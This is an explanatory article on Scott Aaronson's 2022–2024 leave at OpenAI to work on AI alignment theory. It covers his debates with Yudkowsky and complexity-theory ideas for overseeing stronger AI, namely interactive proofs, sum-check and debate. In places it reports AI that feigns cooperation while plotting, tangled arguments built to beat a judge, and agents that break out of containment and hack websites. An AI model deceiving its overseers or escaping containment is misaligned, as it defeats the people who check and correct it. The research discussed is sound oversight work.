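# Scott Aaronson's Move to OpenAI in 2022 to Work on AI Safety Theory

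## The announcement and Aaronson's earlier doubts about AI risk

Scott Aaronson is an American computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing and computational complexity theory. On June 17, 2022, he announced in *OpenAI!*, a post on his blog Shtetl-Optimized, that he would take a year's leave to work at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that developed the GPT language models. He described his job there as thinking about the theoretical foundations of AI safety and alignment. Since around 2005, he had known about the people who worry about AI risk, but he had kept his distance from them. He ended up staying at OpenAI for two years and returned to being a full-time professor in 2024.

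Aaronson earned his bachelor's degree at Cornell and his doctorate at Berkeley. He then taught at MIT for nine years before moving to the University of Texas, where he became founding director of its Quantum Information Center, according to SXSW's 2024 speaker biography, *Scott Aaronson*. Most of his research concerns what quantum computers could and could not do faster than ordinary ones. He started out in AI as a graduate student but switched to quantum computing.

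### Some terms

Computational complexity theory is the mathematical study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. It groups problems into classes, and Aaronson explained the two best known, P and NP, in The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like the size of the input raised to some fixed power, such as deciding whether a number is prime. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding a solution might take exponentially long. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check even though the puzzle may be hard to solve. No one yet knows whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

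AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harms from AI, including misuse. AI alignment, a narrower problem within it, is getting an AI system to do what people want and not what they don't want. This definition is informal. When a reader commenting on the announcement asked how computationally hard alignment is, Aaronson answered that most of the difficulty lay in building a framework that could define what it means to align one agent with another.

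A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did this well enough to hold a coherent conversation. Aaronson told The Texas Orator that earlier chatbots had all been variations on Eliza, a 1960s program, and that GPT-3 was a qualitative leap beyond them.

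GPT-3 also made silly blunders. Ten days after his announcement, Aaronson published an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who pointed out that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child needs about three years. Pinker added that nobody was using it to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, agreed that GPT-3 was a text predictor that would accept any absurd premise and did not model the world as people do, but he was more impressed by it than Pinker was. OpenAI's other new system, DALL-E 2, turned written descriptions into pictures, and Aaronson had used one of its images on the title slide of a talk at a physics conference that spring. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

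### "The Singularity Is Far"

Fourteen years earlier, in *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) had explained why he was not spending his life on such things. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson shared Kurzweil's values. He would have abolished death if he could, and he thought that machines that argued for their own rights with originality and wit would deserve them. If such machines then made humans obsolete, he wrote, he would salute the new overlords. The essay hardly discussed how to keep a powerful AI under control, the question he later went to OpenAI to study.

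His quarrel was with Kurzweil's optimism and timetable. He gave five reasons for working on other things.

The most important reason, he said, was that nobody could yet answer far easier questions. The same reason kept him from spending his days on P versus NP. Theoretical computer scientists can often state a problem precisely and know exactly what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that someone will have to answer anyway. They also learn not to estimate how long the original problem will take, since even Newton and Gauss could make only a little progress.

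His next reason was that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover, as they approach it, some reason why it was the wrong one. Aaronson did not claim to know what could make brain uploading look foolish, but he thought the lack of a known objection counted for less the further ahead one looked. He applied the same caution to quantum computers.

Aaronson also cited comparative advantage. He thought there was little worth saying about the Singularity and that others were already saying it well. In his view, a few people should perhaps devote their lives to it, as a few should worry about asteroid collisions, and their doing so left everyone else with less need to.

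The fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, which treats a person's place in the sequence of all humans as if it were a random draw. If humanity has a vast future, anyone alive today is improbably early, so such a future is less likely than it looks. Aaronson imagined civilizations that grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets and die. If a population doubles every generation and then collapses, the last generation contains about half of everyone who ever lived and the last three contain about seven-eighths, so almost everybody would live near the end. He had also read the rebuttals, and he kept the argument as a check on optimism about the future.

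Aaronson's last reason for doubt was his own experience of AI research. At 12 he tried to write a BASIC program that would pass the Turing test and obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the subroutine for understanding the question. At Cornell he programmed for a robot soccer team, where he learned a great deal about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He thought the field was making exciting progress but still had a very long way to go. He said that, if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

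These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. The Doomsday Argument is a reason to doubt a glorious future, but anyone who takes it seriously also has more reason to study how civilizations end. A commenter named Michael Vassar made much the same objection, arguing that it should make Aaronson more inclined to believe in technologies that could wipe people out, such as advanced nanotechnology. Comparative advantage depends on how many people are already working on the problem and what they need, both of which can change. The case therefore rests mostly on the lack of any tractable question and the long timetable.

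Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been urging people to work on AI risk for years, disputed the timetable in the comments under the 2008 post. He argued that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was far off. People know enough about making a star out of hydrogen to be confident that there is no shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well. A problem feels very hard to anyone who does not know how to solve it, whether the solution is a century or five years away. Yudkowsky wrote that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before they were achieved and five years before.

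The objection is good, and Aaronson had supplied half of it himself. If the greatest mathematicians could not judge how far they were from their goal, a few years of AI research could not justify a guess that AI was centuries away. But the objection is not evidence that AI was close either, because Yudkowsky himself concluded that information about timing was poor. In 2022 Aaronson conceded that he had not predicted such impressive models by then, and added that Yudkowsky had not either.

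In *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Aaronson that hand-coded AI looked far off and that Kurzweil was too optimistic. But he expected machine intelligence to arrive within about half a century through the detailed emulation of human brains. He argued that study could substantially reduce ignorance about such a future, and that good academics stayed away mainly because they found the subject silly. He suggested that Aaronson could do some good by helping to change that.

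Hanson's advice still left open what a complexity theorist would study. One reader, Mitchell Porter, tried to answer that in a comment on the 2008 post. He wrote that the goal was to ensure that the first intelligence far beyond the human level was an ideal moral agent by the standards implicit in human nature. If people and machines maximized expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), this goal could be restated as a required relation between the machine's utility function and everyone else's. Porter admitted that real human minds do not divide neatly into goals and a problem-solver, so Aaronson still did not have the exact problem that his way of working required.

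Aaronson did not think people who worried about AI risk were irrational. After a later video debate with Yudkowsky, he told a hostile commenter in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that being obsessed with the Singularity would be sensible for anyone who believed that it was near and that action now had a fighting chance of changing its character in predictable ways. He accepted neither belief, but looking back in 2022, he mainly emphasized his doubts about the second. He recalled asking what anyone wanted him to do about the danger today, even supposing it was real. He had thought so little was known about a future superintelligence that anything done now would probably be useless or make matters worse.

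### How the offer arose

The invitation began in the comments on Aaronson's blog, where several readers, including Max Ra and Matt Putz, asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question about alignment that someone might actually be able to answer, "even just a small one", and on which he felt he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on subjects merely because he felt he should. He had also asked for a manageable question in 2008, but now he made it a condition for taking part.

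Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike, others at the company and people elsewhere in AI safety, Aaronson decided that he was. He had not yet settled on a research question when he announced the move, but he listed several candidates, including how a weaker agent might check the behavior of a stronger one. He wrote that he had a whole year to work out whether complexity theory could help.

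Aaronson told The Texas Orator that he first suggested waiting for some future year because he had classes to teach. People at OpenAI told him that this was going to be a very big year for AI and that he would want to be there for it. When he objected that his family and students were in Austin, they offered to let him work from there and fly out once a month.

The leave was to start the week after the announcement and last one year. He would work mostly from home in Texas, for family reasons, and occasionally travel to San Francisco. He kept 30% of his time for UT Austin, to run the Quantum Information Center and advise his students and postdocs. He named Leike, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever as colleagues. Schulman and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. Aaronson had signed a non-disclosure agreement but planned to blog his general thoughts on safety.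 At the end of the year he meant to return to full-time teaching and to quantum computing, which he called his main intellectual love.

In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson later described himself as a temporary contractor without equity in the company, and World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson* calls him a guest researcher. He planned to work as a theorist rather than an engineer, and told a reader who thought him too old for AI at 41 that he would be doing complexity theory, as he always had, in a new domain. He hesitated most over not teaching his quantum information course that year, which some students had been counting on.

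### From one year to two

Aaronson's plan to spend only one year at OpenAI held for most of that year. At the end of June 2022, he told Pinker that he was going there "for now, only a year". That November, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he still told students in Austin that he was on a one-year leave. The host of AXRP (2023), a podcast about alignment research, also introduced him as spending a year at the company in an interview released on April 11, 2023.

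By about the end of June 2023, Aaronson's term at OpenAI had grown from one year to two. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, a roundtable that he posted on July 29 and dated to a month earlier, Aaronson (2023) said he had accepted OpenAI's offer a year before, "for two years now". The extension therefore probably dates from the spring or early summer of 2023, when the original year was running out.

Aaronson did not explain the second year on any of these occasions. He may have stayed because he enjoyed the job, as he told The Texas Orator that November, or because he had unfinished work. At the roundtable, he said that his method for watermarking GPT's output, which hides a statistical signal in the text so that others can identify its origin, might be deployed in the near future.

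In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Aaronson wrote in *Updates!* that his contract would expire the following summer. Leike and Sutskever, who had recruited him and were his bosses, both resigned in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which included Aaronson and worked on how to control future AI systems smarter than people. On May 17, Daily Maverick (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its other research. Aaronson did not leave in protest. He wrote the following week that his leave was due to end that summer anyway, which is consistent with his November post.

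Aaronson had finished his two-year leave and was a professor again by September 2024 at the latest. He announced this in *In Support of SB 1047*, while California's AI safety bill was waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the bill was on Newsom's desk on September 9, and he had until September 30 to decide.

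Aaronson returned to the post he had left. His website lists him as on leave for the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24, and now as Schlumberger Centennial Chair of Computer Science and director of the Quantum Information Center. His first course back, in the fall of 2024, was Introduction to Quantum Information Science. In the fall of 2026 he taught AI Alignment Theory.

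## Why he joined OpenAI, and how the decision was received

Aaronson went to OpenAI because he had come to believe that useful work on alignment was possible. He gave his fullest explanation in a November 2022 lecture to the Effective Altruism club at UT Austin, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He reminded them that a problem has to be tractable as well as big. In his experience, a science could make progress only if it had experiments or other observations, or a rigorous mathematical theory. For example, nobody had built a large-scale quantum computer, but theorists could still prove theorems about one. Without experiments or proofs, researchers can't learn that they have taken a wrong path. He feared that such a field would fall into "cult-like dynamics", where the important problems are whichever ones its leaders say are important.

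For years, alignment had seemed to Aaronson to lack both experiments and a theory. After GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 appeared, he told students that these systems were no danger to the world, but that researchers could try out safety measures on them and see what worked. He called this the key change of the past three years. A theory was also beginning to develop. Paul Christiano, a former student of his at MIT who had helped start OpenAI's safety group, had laid foundations for it along with others. In his announcement, Aaronson wrote that the theory, like the Web or quantum computing in 1992, was still ridiculously primitive, but that he could see how much more people might build on it. The new systems made him even more optimistic than the theory did.

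None of this required superhuman AI to be close. When a reader asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, Aaronson answered that "the next few decades" still felt like a really aggressive forecast, though less so than before. But he had changed his mind about how AI might get there. He told the students that Kurzweil used to show graphs of computing power overtaking the brain and assume that intelligence would follow. This had sounded to him like the stupidest thesis he had ever heard, but he said Kurzweil had turned out to be "way more right than most of us expected".

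### Present harms and future ones

Aaronson also needed a reason to think that work on GPT-3 would help with far more powerful systems. In the announcement, he described two mutually hostile groups of people who worried about AI. One mostly feared that machine learning would perpetuate racial and gender biases, and the other that superhuman AI would destroy the planet. Aaronson held what he called the "possibly-naïve belief" that these fears were two ends of a single continuum, with spam, surveillance and propaganda in between. He thought that people who learned to align current AI, constantly checking their theories against real systems, would have a better chance of aligning future AI.

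One commenter, Milk and Cigarettes, thought the continuum claim missed the point of both groups. The commenter saw bias as a problem of automation, in which people hand decisions to a powerful but dumb machine that cannot handle nuance. The other group worries about intelligence, which the commenter considered the opposite of automation. Aaronson replied only to a side remark that superintelligence was probably a mirage. The objection has some merit, since a method that stops a model from repeating slurs may do nothing about a model with plans of its own. But a weaker version of the claim is still defensible, that some of the knowledge carries over, though nobody knows in advance how much.

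Another reader asked what he thought of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers formerly at Google, and said some critics saw the talk of "AI safety" as whitewash for a powerful elite. Aaronson replied that he had read their tweets and op-eds but would not judge their research before reading their papers. He asked for any papers relevant to technical projects he could take up, and the reader sent him one. Someone else was uneasy that AI safety companies seemed to employ no trained ethicists. Aaronson answered that he could fully support a program that covered everything from bias to the eventual prospect of AI overtaking people. He had less patience with critics who cared only about bias, ridiculed long-term worries and seemed mainly interested in blaming "tech bros".

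Some readers thought he had picked the wrong problem. The computer scientist William Gasarch considered global warming far more serious than anything in AI, and within AI he mostly feared the loss of jobs. Aaronson said that Gasarch was plausibly right about global warming, but that a complexity theorist had very little to say about it, and that AI might help by designing new materials. A commenter called AI Skeptic wrote that good researchers such as Stuart Russell were already thinking about AI risk, and that Aaronson might do more good by helping to cut the energy use of computing. Aaronson answered that such considerations had persuaded him for 15 years, but that GPT-3 now raised ethical problems continuous with those of future AI, such as student plagiarism. He wrote that these might not be the world's most pressing problems, but that they were arguably more pressing than the ones he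 normally worked on.

That last reply is modest and hard to fault. In 2008 he had used comparative advantage as a reason to leave AI safety to others, and now it favored AI safety over climate change. His reply shows that AI safety was a better use of his year than most of the alternatives he would actually have taken up, though not that it was the best use.

### Whether he had waited too long

Critics on social media soon accused Aaronson of waiting to work on AI safety until it was respectable. In an update on June 18, the day after the announcement, he admitted this but defended it. He argued that almost no research program he could think of had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so the best time to join a fringe subject was arguably when one could foresee its path into the mainstream. He had done that with quantum computing as a teenager in the 1990s.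 Had he tried to be right about AI earlier, he might also have had to take many dubious worries seriously. He admitted that this reasoning could be self-serving.

A commenter named niplav called this a bad norm, arguing that if everybody waited for a path to respectability, there would never be one, because somebody has to speak up first and make it easier for others. Niplav guessed that climate science had depended on people who looked like cranks in the 1960s and 1970s. "You're right, of course," Aaronson replied. He said every field needs a prophet who puts up with sneers a decade or two before technical progress is possible, and he named David Deutsch in quantum computing and Yudkowsky in AI safety. He said it also needs "gentrifiers" who arrive once progress is possible, as Umesh Vazirani, Daniel Simon and Peter Shor did in quantum computing. Aaronson said he could only ever be a gentrifier,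 because he could not bear to have no scientific answer to the sneers.

So Aaronson was now attributing to his temperament what he had first presented as a sensible rule. His answer is also slightly at odds with his main argument. If alignment could make no progress without experiments or mathematics, then its prophets were useful mainly because they drew attention and people to the problem, and he had withheld his own attention. He later judged himself more harshly than niplav had, writing in May 2024 that his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject now seemed "like a huge mistake".

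### What weak systems can show about strong ones

About two weeks before Aaronson's announcement, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Aaronson called his "litany of doom". As Aaronson summarized it, Yudkowsky thought that humanity had ignored his warnings and was almost certainly doomed, and that no direction in safety research looked promising. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would see through any proposed strategy and pretend to cooperate while secretly plotting. Aaronson found it ironic that Yudkowsky had despaired just as Aaronson came to see plenty to do.

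A reader named fred, who shared many of Yudkowsky's views, argued in a comment on the announcement that experiments might not help. If researchers test their safety methods on weak systems, he said, the results become obsolete as soon as somebody builds a much stronger one. But testing the methods on the strongest possible system may itself cause a disaster. He compared such tests to studying reactor safety by constantly running reactors at the edge of meltdown.

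Aaronson's description of GPT-3 strengthens this objection. He told the students in Austin that such systems had no persistent identity and could not form any intention beyond predicting the next token. Researchers can use a model like that to test whether a filter blocks hate speech, or whether training on human feedback makes answers more useful. But because it cannot plot against anybody, they cannot use it to test whether a safety method would hold against a model that can.

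Aaronson and Yudkowsky argued this point at their 2023 roundtable. Yudkowsky said that the new generation of researchers worked on small problems because they could solve them, and that their solutions would not scale. He wanted an international treaty that would keep AI chips in monitored data centers and forbid training anything more powerful than GPT-4, with governments ready to destroy a data center that broke the rules. Aaronson replied that, in his 25 years in computer science, researchers who could not solve a huge problem had broken off smaller and smaller pieces until they reached one they could solve. He conceded that this time there might not be enough time for that method to work. He could imagine a threat so imminent that he would support intervention, but he was not ready to, because he worried that the intervention itself would cause a catastrophe.

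The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will improve. If it improves gradually, researchers can study each generation of systems, and some of what they learn may apply to the next. If it improves too fast for that, small results will not add up in time, even if each one is sound.

### "Reform AI Alignment"

In November 2022, Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* named his position after a branch of Judaism, as a joking reply to people who call the fear of AI a religion. The "Orthodox" branch included Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The "Reform" branch included Aaronson himself and, as far as he could tell, a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between the two branches.

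| Question | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What will decide the outcome? | A few elite engineers, over a decade or two | AI together with wars, climate change and politics |
| Is public outreach worthwhile? | Only to a limited extent | Yes, it is close to a moral duty |
| What is the main danger? | An AI that deceives people and pursues its own goals | That, but at least as much people who use AI as a weapon |
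| Is research on existing systems useful? | Not very | It is one of the only ways to get feedback |
| How fast will the crisis come? | Possibly within hours or days | Slowly, with informed people seeing it decades ahead |
| Should someone take drastic action to stop dangerous AI? | Perhaps, for example through worldwide surveillance | Such an act could cause the calamity |
| What about mainstream science? | It is too slow, and its norms are an obstacle | Safety researchers need it on board |
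| Is intelligence alone enough to take over? | Yes, it would find the resources it needs | No, it would need power, machinery and probably human allies |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, went through the list in a comment. He thought it was roughly fair, if lopsided, on the engineers, the public, misuse and research on existing systems, and he defended the Orthodox side on all of these. He estimated that people would be able to destroy the world with AI perhaps a year before AI could deceive and plan well enough to do so by itself. He put the chance that they would do it in that year at about 5%, and the risk from misaligned AI much higher. He also asked how studying DALL-E's failures could help anyone align an AI that might be lying. He considered the rest of the list a caricature. Even Yudkowsky often spoke of six months rather than hours, and Kokotajlo expected the change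 to take between a few months and a few years.

Another commenter complained that the labels did not match the real groups, since many people who did not expect doom were also wary of campaigning in public. That seems right. "Reform" describes how Aaronson wanted to do research, with existing systems and ordinary scientific standards, better than it describes a coherent set of predictions, because someone can value experiments on today's models and still expect a sudden crisis.

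### The choice of employer

In an online forum discussion among people concerned about AI risk, one participant suspected that Aaronson's reputation would matter more than his research, because other researchers would find it easier to follow a respected theorist into alignment and would bring their graduate students. Another warned that famous recruits from outside machine learning might not impress the leaders of that field. Many people who approved of Aaronson's new subject had doubts about the company. One thought the worst realistic outcome was that he would give OpenAI unwarranted confidence in how well aligned its systems were. Another would have preferred him to take the year off to work on his own and share what he saw fit. The thread as a whole was friendly.

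A comment by the theorist Boaz Barak under Aaronson's announcement suggests that AI safety still had little standing among his colleagues. Barak wrote that the people sneering need not worry, since it was not yet respectable, mainstream or high-status, though Aaronson might change that.

A blog reader asked why he had not joined Christiano's new organization, the Alignment Research Center, instead. Aaronson replied that working at OpenAI would not stop him from talking to anyone else, and that he had just had tea with Stuart Russell. His reply did not really explain the choice. A year of independent work would have spared him the company's secrecy, but it would also have kept him further from the models and the engineers, and his argument for the move was that people could now learn from real systems.

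A reader named Max was surprised that Aaronson had signed a non-disclosure agreement, which Max thought was bad for science, and asked whether he would accept the same terms from a university. Aaronson did not answer the question about universities. He said the agreement protected OpenAI's intellectual property, such as details of its models that gave it a competitive edge, and that he did not care much about these or plan to work on them. OpenAI wanted him to publish his research on complexity theory and safety. But he also had to keep quiet about information that would help people judge how dangerous the company's systems were. Five months later, he told an audience in Austin that he could speak freely about safety but not about what OpenAI's newest systems could do.

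Some suspected that OpenAI had hired him for show. In the June 18 update, he wrote that he could not prove otherwise and that people would have to judge by his work. But he said OpenAI's people had discussed the questions with him in detail and with open minds. His impression was that they were sincere about safety, and he wrote that he would not have joined without it.

### After Leike and Sutskever left

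The suspicion returned in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever had resigned. Aaronson wrote that Leike's departure had shocked him. He said that in two years he had never found "a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that everyone he had met was earnest about getting AI right, though he had mostly met people who worked on safety. He thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives, and how much of its computing power a company should set aside for alignment, but said he did not know the answers.

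Readers pressed Aaronson on whether he was free to criticize OpenAI. He replied that, as far as he knew, he was under no agreement that barred him from doing so, or from mentioning any other agreement he had signed. Another reader pointed to reports that departing employees could lose their equity if they refused to sign such an agreement. This did not affect Aaronson, who had no equity.

John Schilling, a commenter, wrote that if the smoke-filled room existed, nobody would have let Aaronson into it. Aaronson granted that he could not rule out such a room, but thought it much likelier that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in the mission and disagreed, sometimes wildly, about what it required. Another commenter, hnau, had a less sinister theory. Hnau wrote that technology companies often keep a "science project", a team meant to placate valued technical staff, and that if Aaronson could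 not spot the one at OpenAI, "maybe it's you".

Aaronson's testimony is decent evidence against a cynical conspiracy, since he had no shares to protect and had not promised to keep quiet about the company's faults. It is much weaker evidence against hnau's theory, because a researcher's colleagues can be sincere and attentive while the people who allocate money and computing power largely ignore him. The failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 convinced Aaronson that nobody would slow AI down because safety researchers had bad feelings about it. He thought that would take dramatic evidence, so he began to give more weight to research that tests whether models have dangerous abilities.

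### His forecasts, and his views in 2026

In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson had guessed that in perhaps five years people like him would use AI as a research assistant, at least to prove the lemmas in their papers. He was using it this way in less than three years. In September 2025 he described working through a proof with GPT-5, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). The model's first attempt was wrong, he told it why, and after a few rounds it gave him something better, much as a graduate student might. He thought at the time that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good. *The QMA Singularity* presents the result, which concerns problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check and limits how close to certainty any general-purpose method can bring such a check.

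That judgment lasted about a year. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models. The ones that mattered most to Aaronson, he wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward for as long as he had known her. Another result settled a question that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, contrary to what most experts expected. A month later, AI proved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009, as he reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). By September he had already written, in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), that AI outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge. In 2022 he had considered "decades" an aggressive forecast for AGI, and whether or not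 these systems qualify, he had again underestimated AI's progress.

The speed of AI progress bears on Aaronson's argument with Yudkowsky. In 2022 he pictured a slow crisis that informed people could see coming decades ahead, and in 2023 he acknowledged that ordinary science might run out of time. AI went from muddled answers about zebras and cheetahs to major open problems in four years. That leaves much less time for the patient work on small problems that Aaronson was counting on. It does not prove Yudkowsky right about the outcome, because a model that can prove theorems won't necessarily try to harm anyone.

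He has conceded much of this. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, skeptics like him said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened, he wrote, so he was keeping to the skeptics' own terms. He said that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes. He did not adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. He was still enormously uncertain about how life would turn out, but had hardly any doubt that it would revolve around AI and how well people managed to direct it.

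His tone grew more urgent in November, when Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to begin improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. He gave no date of his own. Five days later, on November 25, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the past week looked much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for people who work on hard math problems.

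## What he thought complexity theory could offer alignment

In his June 2022 announcement, Aaronson named three questions he might work on at OpenAI. One was how a weak agent can check the behavior of a strong one. Another was what it means to explain a neural network's output, and how hard it is to find an explanation. The last was how to learn in an environment where a wrong query can kill the learner. He had spent that week meeting AI safety researchers in the Bay Area and found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was.

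### How a weak agent can check a strong one

If P does not equal NP, finding a solution is sometimes much harder than recognizing one. A person could then supervise a more capable machine by checking the solutions it finds. Aaronson saw a similar gap in machine learning, where it is usually easier to recognize pictures of cats than to produce them. But this gap was much smaller than the exponential one that theorists conjectured for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, and engineers could use the picture generators to improve the recognizers. He wanted a mathematical model of this gap and wanted to know how far a checker could widen it by asking questions.

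For an NP problem, the stronger party can hand over a solution. Other claims have no known short proof of that kind. Whether White can force a win in chess, for example, depends on every reply Black might make, and nobody could read a list of them all. An interactive proof avoids this problem by letting a verifier question a prover. The verifier has little time and chooses some of its questions at random, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has at most a small chance of getting a false one accepted.

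IP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle this way in polynomial time, the same limit on steps that defines P. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990, researchers proved that the two classes are the same, a theorem written IP = PSPACE.

OpenAI's case for hiring Aaronson relied heavily on this theorem. He explained its appeal to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, by imagining a superintelligent alien that visits Earth. The alien would beat everyone at chess. More surprisingly, it could prove to people whether White has a forced win, even if they did not trust it. The proof would take only a short conversation and small calculations on their side. The people at OpenAI hoped to have a human act as the verifier and an AI as the prover.

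The proof of the theorem relies on a procedure called sum-check. For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy. The prover claims that the four values of g, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 4. This is true, since the values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. A verifier could add four numbers, but with 50 variables there would be more than a quadrillion, so it needs a way to check the claim without adding them all. Both parties work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

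1. The prover adds up g over the two values of y and sends the result as a formula in x. Since g(x, 0) = x and g(x, 1) = 3x, the formula is 4x.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 10. The formula gives 40, so the prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 40.
4. The prover sends g(10, y) = 10 + 20y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 30 = 40.
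5. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The verifier works out g(10, 7) for itself, also gets 49, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4x, because the verifier would get 4 at the second step. The verifier accepts only straight lines, because g contains no higher powers of x or y, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 5x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at x = 0. At x = 10 the prover has committed to 50 when the true value is 40, so it needs another false line, such as 10 + 30y. At y = 7 that line gives 18, but the verifier's own calculation gives 49, so the verifier rejects the claim. The prover succeeds only if a random choice falls where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of that over the two rounds is less than 2%, and a larger modulus makes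 it smaller.

With 50 variables, the procedure takes 50 rounds, and the verifier still evaluates g only once. To use it on logical claims, theorists turn logic into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes the product AB, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. These formulas agree with ordinary logic when A and B are 0 or 1, but they also have values at numbers such as 10 or 7, where the verifier can detect a lie. Aaronson told Filan that this was the key trick in the proof of IP = PSPACE. Games such as chess require further steps because the players take turns.

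### Christiano and debate

Aaronson said Christiano had done more than anyone else to bring these ideas into AI safety. He remarked that he was following his student, when students usually follow their professors. Christiano had taken Aaronson's course on quantum complexity theory at MIT, and his course project grew into a joint paper on quantum money. He then earned a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley before turning to AI safety full-time. Aaronson thought Christiano had helped persuade OpenAI that theoretical computer science was central to alignment.

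One of Christiano's proposals is iterated amplification, in which people use an AI system they trust to help them check the next, more capable one. Another is debate, which he proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human decides which has the better case. Aaronson compared this to hearing physicists talk about imaginary time and wormholes. He could not tell whether to believe any one of them, but he was a little better at judging when they argued with each other.

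Debate also has a mathematical version, with a polynomial-time judge in place of the human. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge who hears only one side can settle only problems in NP. In chess, for example, one debater claims that White can force a win and plays White, while the other plays Black. The judge only has to follow that one game, because if the claim is false, a perfect opponent will find moves that prevent the win.

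In practice, a debater may build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that reduces this problem. Under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The result makes the theory more realistic, but it does not show that human judges will be as reliable as the judge in the theorem.

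By then Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and was looking for more people to work on such questions. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), he invited specialists in complexity theory and other fields to a meeting in London that October and pointed them to a new £15 million research fund. In his keynote, the subject of *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he said that nobody yet knew whether alignment was a security problem, with an AI as the adversary, or a search for training methods that lead to good behavior. Interactive proofs are designed for the adversarial case. If alignment is instead a search for training methods, knowing how to train honest systems would matter more than having a protocol that detects lies.

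### The missing specification

Sum-check works because both parties agree on what g is, and chess also has exact rules. But nobody has written down a formula for whether an AI is being nice to humans, and Aaronson called this the heart of the problem with using interactive proofs for alignment. Formal verification has the same limitation, because programmers must specify what software should do before they can prove that it does it. Aaronson told Filan that he had never managed to turn the comparison between provers and AI systems into more than an analogy.

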